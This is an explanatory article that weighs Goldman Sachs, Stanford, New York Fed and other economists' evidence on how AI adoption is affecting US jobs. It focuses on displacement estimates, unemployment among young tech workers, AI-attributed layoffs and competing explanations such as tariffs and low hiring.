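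Acemoglu's low share of tasks depends on research by Neil Thompson of MIT and colleagues into which tasks would be worth automating with computer vision, which is AI that interprets images. The costs of computer vision are a weak guide to those of language models. By June 2026, Goldman had found that AI coding agents cost less than human developers, though other kinds of work faced more constraints (Bu, 2026, *First Cracks Appear in AI's Impact on Jobs*). Acemoglu's 4.6% now looks too low for programming, but the low cost of coding agents doesn't establish that companies will automate 25% of all work.

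A smaller productivity gain need not mean fewer lasting job losses. Applying Goldman's displacement rule to Acemoglu's 2024 productivity estimate implies that AI displaces only about 0.5% of workers. But on the Goldman Sachs podcast in June 2026, Acemoglu predicted net job losses of less than "two to four percent" within five years. Unless he has raised his productivity estimate considerably, he must think that AI can put many people out of work without making the economy much more productive.

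### Will displaced workers find new jobs?

Briggs expects displaced workers to find new jobs mainly because technology has created most of the new jobs since 1940. Goldman calculated from estimates by Autor and his co-authors that new occupations account for more than 85% of employment growth since then. In January 2026, Briggs and Dong cited as recent examples the more than six million Americans in computer-related occupations that are at most 30–40 years old, and another 8–9 million in roles that depend on the gig economy, e-commerce, content creation or video games.

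Briggs also argues that the US labor market is large enough to absorb the workers AI displaces. It creates around 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million. A 5% increase in job creation would add 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million in a decade, which is the number of workers he expects AI to displace. This calculation doesn't show that job creation will speed up.

Acemoglu replied that "no general law of economics" makes job creation match job destruction. Creation exceeded destruction in the 1950s and 1960s, but it has mostly fallen short since the late 1970s, and the share of men without college degrees who have jobs has dropped considerably. The 85% figure is compatible with this because an 80-year average can include four bad decades for some workers. Acemoglu's forecast doesn't depend on AI being different from earlier technologies. He expects limited net losses if the pattern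 since the 1970s continues, this time in office jobs, and larger ones over 10–15 years if companies keep investing in AI that replaces workers instead of AI that helps them.

The new jobs may also not suit the workers AI displaces. Evan Tylenda, another Goldman analyst, said demand is strong for cleaners, home healthcare workers, electricians and engineers. A displaced credit analyst may not want either of the first two jobs or be qualified for the other two.

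Goldman's evidence suggests that displacement can do lasting harm to workers even when its effect on national unemployment is temporary. Mei found that people who had lost jobs in AI-exposed occupations since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers. They were also about ten percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). AI may not have caused all of those job losses, but Mei found effects of similar size in data on earlier technologies going back to 1979, in which displaced workers also had slower earnings growth for years. These delays matter for the forecast because Briggs expects unemployment to rise by less than a point only if most displaced workers find new jobs within a year.

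### How much the past can tell us

Thompson expects displacement to be slower than AI's capabilities suggest. Before a company can automate a task, it has to give the AI the necessary information, which may include private records, and the system has to cost less than the worker. He expects large businesses to automate sooner than small ones, and thinks some tasks may never be worth automating. Companies automated only a fraction of the routine work that computers seemed able to take over in the 1980s. If he is right, the transition may take longer than the ten years Goldman assumes, and the yearly effect on unemployment would be smaller.

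Thompson also argues that the effect on workers depends on which part of their job AI takes over. Satellite navigation replaced the most expert part of taxi driving, knowing the routes, so many more people could become drivers and wages fell. Spell-checkers replaced the least expert part of proofreading, and there are now fewer proofreaders, but those who remain earn more. Goldman's displacement estimates would not count the taxi drivers who kept working for less money. Thompson thinks it is too early to know whether new work will make up for the jobs that disappear.

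Briggs accepts that few technologies have been as broadly useful as electricity or computers, and that economists should be "fairly humble" about extrapolating from them. His biggest caveat is that Goldman's analysis leaves out artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He had no strong view on how close AGI was, but expected it to bring much larger productivity gains and probably replace more workers. He and Dong included a similar caveat in January 2026, when they doubted that AI would permanently raise unemployment "as long as human labor maintains a competitive advantage" in some parts of production.

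## What early effects has Goldman Sachs found among technology and young workers?

In August 2025, Goldman Sachs found no sign that AI was affecting the US labor market as a whole, but in December 2026, Briggs and Dong reported a statistically significant link between businesses' use of AI and weaker employment. The bank's evidence on young technology workers has been less consistent.

### What the 2025 data showed

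Briggs and Dong looked for an effect across the economy by comparing AI exposure with labor market outcomes. Goldman Sachs reported no significant correlation between exposure and job growth, unemployment, job finding, layoffs, weekly hours or hourly pay. If AI were displacing many workers, the more exposed parts of the economy should have been doing worse.

Low adoption explains the result better than bad exposure scores do, since only about 9% of companies were using AI in regular production. The scores were probably reliable. Briggs told the Goldman Sachs podcast that they had been good at predicting which sectors went on to use AI. The result is evidence against a large effect, but a small one could easily have gone unnoticed.

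Employment growth had fallen below trend in marketing consulting, graphic design, office administration and telephone call centers, where companies reported that AI was reducing their need for labor. The economists looked at industries where such reports already existed, so these results are a poor guide to how widespread the effect was.

Technology was the largest sector with signs of trouble. Its share of US employment had grown in an almost straight line for about 20 years, then began to fall in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Tech companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and reversing that would have returned the share to its earlier trend. But the share fell below that trend, which Briggs and Dong thought was "probably related to AI automation".

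This test assumes that tech would otherwise have kept gaining share at the same pace. Higher interest rates could also have slowed its growth, and companies that overhired may cut too many jobs when they correct the mistake. AI is unlikely to have caused the first part of the decline, because companies had barely had time to try ChatGPT, let alone reorganize around it.

### Unemployment among young tech workers

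The bank's most quoted finding from 2025 was that unemployment among people aged 20–30 in tech-exposed occupations had risen by almost 3 percentage points since the start of the year, more than for people of the same age in other occupations or for tech workers of all ages. Rogelberg (2025), in *Goldman Sachs economist warns Gen Z tech workers are first*, gave the increase as "about 3%", which would be only 0.15 percentage points if the rate had started at 5%.

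The two comparison groups help rule out simple explanations. A bad job market for young people in general would also have hurt those outside tech, and layoffs across tech would also have hurt older workers in the industry. But a hiring freeze in tech would mainly hurt people trying to enter the industry, and the comparison can't distinguish a freeze caused by AI from one caused by high interest rates or earlier over-hiring.

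AI might also reduce hiring before it can do the work. George Lee, co-head of the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, said on the same podcast that chief executives were unsure what AI would do for them, and that hiring fewer juniors seemed less risky than dismissing experienced staff.

Goldman's public summary doesn't include the data source or sample size. The usual source for US unemployment by age and occupation is the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a paper by Stanford University economists, lists it among sources that lack either the detail or the precision to track young workers in AI-exposed occupations. If a survey reached 500 young tech workers in each of two periods and their unemployment rate rose from 5% to 8%, the margin of error on that 3-point rise would be about 3 points.

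*Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that unemployment among young tech workers was back in line with the rate for the wider tech workforce by the end of May 2026, but was above it again by December. Hiring may have recovered and then weakened again, but a small sample could also produce this pattern by chance. The December comparison is also weaker evidence than the original one, because young workers normally have higher unemployment than older ones.

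### How the finding of no correlation changed

In December 2025, Goldman economist Ronnie Walker still found no relationship between AI exposure and labor market outcomes across the economy. But companies that discussed AI in connection with their workforce cut job openings more sharply than others that year, according to *What CEOs say about AI and what they mean about layoffs* (Lichtenberg, 2025).

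Hiring was also weak at the companies that talked most about tariffs. Some of them planned to offset higher costs by hiring less or by investing in AI. At those companies, tariffs would explain both the AI investment and the weak hiring, so a correlation between the two would not mean that AI was replacing workers. Goldman's investment bankers also saw little deliberate replacement. That November, they said 11% of their clients were using AI to reduce headcount, while 47% were using it to raise productivity and revenue, Axios reported.

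In April 2026, Elsie Peng combined Goldman's displacement score with an index, developed by International Monetary Fund economists, of how well AI complements workers in each occupation. She did this to account for differences between exposed occupations. Customer service representatives and interior designers are both exposed to AI, for example, but AI is more likely to assist designers than replace them because their work is less structured and requires site visits.

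Peng estimated that over the previous year, AI had eliminated about 25,000 jobs a month by substituting for workers and added about 9,000 a month by augmenting them, or making them more productive and increasing demand for what they produce. The net loss of 16,000 jobs a month raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points, according to Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026). With a single exposure score, the gains and losses would partly cancel out, which may be one reason the earlier tests found nothing.

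Peng inferred the 16,000 figure from a regression, a statistical method that here relates employment in different occupations to their AI scores. If clerical work was shrinking for other reasons, the estimate could include some of that decline. Peng thought the true loss was probably smaller, because the figure doesn't fully capture hiring for data centers or the extra demand that AI creates by raising productivity and incomes.

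The losses fell mainly on younger workers. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month* that in the occupations most exposed to substitution, the unemployment gap between workers under 30 and those aged 31–50 had widened sharply from its pre-pandemic average. The pay gap between the two groups was also wider in more exposed occupations.

By the end of May, Goldman's estimate of the net loss had fallen to about 11,000 jobs a month. Lichtenberg attributed the drop to data center construction, which was adding about 9,000 jobs a month. If Goldman had subtracted those jobs from the losses, losses elsewhere must have grown to about 20,000. But Lichtenberg later described the 11,000 as the loss in "AI-affected industries", which may not include construction. The lower figure is therefore weak evidence that AI was displacing fewer people.

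An August report extended the analysis to other countries and found that, since the second half of 2022, job openings had grown more slowly in industries more exposed to automation, especially in Germany, Australia and the US. The effects were stronger for entry-level workers. Call center employment was 39% below trend in the US, 33% in Canada and 27% in Germany, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement* (2026). Purely American causes can't explain all three shortfalls, though companies in all three countries may also have moved call centers abroad. Goldman still described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", as Wilkins (2026) noted in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*.

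In December, Briggs and Dong found that subsectors with higher AI adoption had weaker payroll growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment. Lichtenberg reported that the bank called the relationship statistically significant, meaning it is unlikely to be due to chance, though it could still be small.

The economists had also changed their test. In 2025 they used AI exposure, which depends on the kind of work people do. The December result uses AI adoption, which companies choose. Companies under pressure to cut costs may be more likely both to adopt AI and to stop hiring.

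| Published | Finding across the economy | Unemployment among young tech workers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | No significant correlation with AI exposure | Up almost 3 points since the start of 2025 |
| December 2025 | No relationship with AI exposure | Not given |
| April 2026 | 16,000 fewer jobs a month (model estimate) | Not given |
| May 2026 | 11,000 fewer jobs a month (model estimate) | In line with all tech workers |
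| December 2026 | Significant link between adoption and weaker employment | Above the rate for all tech workers |

### Layoffs and data center jobs

The December tracker also counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. It showed construction jobs linked to data centers 319,000 above their normal trend since 2022, up from 212,000 in the May tracker. The two figures measure different things, so the difference of 111,000 is not the number of jobs AI has created.

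The layoff figure is a running total of announcements, so it still includes a designer who lost a job in 2023 and found another a month later. The construction figure compares employment with an estimate of what it would otherwise have been, so a job drops out when the work ends. Most of the construction jobs are temporary, because a finished data center needs few staff.

The layoff count also leaves out companies that stop hiring or don't replace people who leave, but it may include cuts that had little to do with AI. Economist Brad DeLong argued in 2025 that companies were using AI as a scapegoat when they were really cautious because of economic uncertainty, as Rogelberg reported.

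Layoffs attributed to AI have also varied widely from month to month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counted a record 38,579 in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. For comparison, US employers laid off 1.6 million people for all reasons in September, according to Lichtenberg.

### Losing a job and failing to get one

Pierfrancesco Mei's October 2026 study of displaced workers found that losing an AI-exposed job delayed the return to full-time work by about five weeks for people 35 or older, but by only three weeks for younger people. Younger workers also held fewer temporary jobs before returning to full-time work. Mei called this "an encouraging sign" for recent graduates, though it seems at first to contradict the evidence on young workers.

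But the data came from a government survey of people who had lost jobs, so it could not include graduates who never got one, as Lichtenberg pointed out. Young workers may recover faster from a layoff and still have more trouble getting hired in the first place.

Mei's results are also preliminary. The full sample had more than 15,000 displaced workers, but they lost their jobs between 2016 and 2025, and only some had worked in AI-exposed occupations. The latest survey describes people's situation in January 2026, when hardly anyone who lost a job in 2025 had been looking for work for a full year. Mei's ten-point gap in unemployment after a year therefore probably depends on extrapolation or on earlier job losses.

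### Stanford's evidence on workers aged 22–25

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP, which gave them a much larger sample than a household survey could. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms the researchers could follow from January 2021 through June 2026.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. This left employment in the exposed group 19% lower relative to the other group than at the start, a gap that had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the economists found no widespread displacement across the economy.

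The gap came mainly from reduced hiring rather than more people leaving their jobs. It persisted when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded tech firms and computer occupations, so the end of the pandemic tech boom can't be the whole explanation. It appeared in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, but not in those where AI mostly complements workers, as one would expect from Peng's distinction between substitution and augmentation.

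The study does not establish that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when the economists control for occupations' education levels, which could mean that graduates are struggling for another reason, or that AI is affecting graduates in particular. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The economists found that companies had adjusted employment rather than base pay, whereas Peng found a wider pay gap for young workers in exposed occupations.

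### The New York Fed's evidence against a large AI effect

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found little sign of a distinct AI effect in job postings. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) compares postings for occupations with high and low AI exposure, relative to the quarter before ChatGPT's release. If AI had reduced demand for exposed workers, postings for the two groups should have moved together before the release and diverged afterward.

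Job postings for occupations exposed to AI began to fall behind before 2022. The decline did not clearly speed up after ChatGPT came out, and the gap stabilized after 2023, even as AI improved. Within exposed occupations, postings for junior and senior roles moved roughly in parallel. The economists concluded that AI might be contributing to the slowdown in hiring but was not the main cause.

This is a serious problem for Goldman's evidence on job openings. In May 2026, Peng and Walker estimated that the office jobs most exposed to substitution had about 450,000 fewer openings than in 2019, according to Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs says AI job-loss fears are overblown*. That comparison includes any decline before ChatGPT. The August report's comparison, which starts in the second half of 2022, may also include some of that decline.

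It is less of a problem for the Stanford study, which measures employment rather than job postings. A company can advertise a junior position and then hire someone older, or nobody. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position by November 2022, so the later decline was not just a return to normal. The gap they measured kept growing through mid-2026, after the New York Fed's postings data ended.

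### Tariffs, immigration and low hiring

In March 2026, Goldman Sachs reported that Briggs attributed the slowdown in US job growth since mid-2025 to tariffs and lower immigration, not AI. Uncertainty about tariffs made employers less confident about hiring. Lower immigration slows job growth by reducing the number of available workers, but it does not explain higher unemployment among young tech workers well, because they would face less competition for jobs.

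Low hiring in general explains young people's difficulties better than AI does. In September 2026, new hires amounted to 3.4% of employment and layoffs to 1%, and by November the four-week average of new unemployment claims was the lowest on record, according to Lichtenberg. When hiring and layoffs are both low, workers tend to keep their jobs, but people looking for a first job struggle. Briggs said in 2025 that low hiring accounted for much of recent graduates' trouble, and that the connection to AI was often "a little bit overstated".

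But low hiring everywhere would not explain why young people in exposed occupations have fallen so far behind others their age. Higher interest rates are one possible cause, but the Stanford gap persisted when the economists controlled for them, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, though nobody has yet separated its share from the effects of education and of trends that began before ChatGPT.
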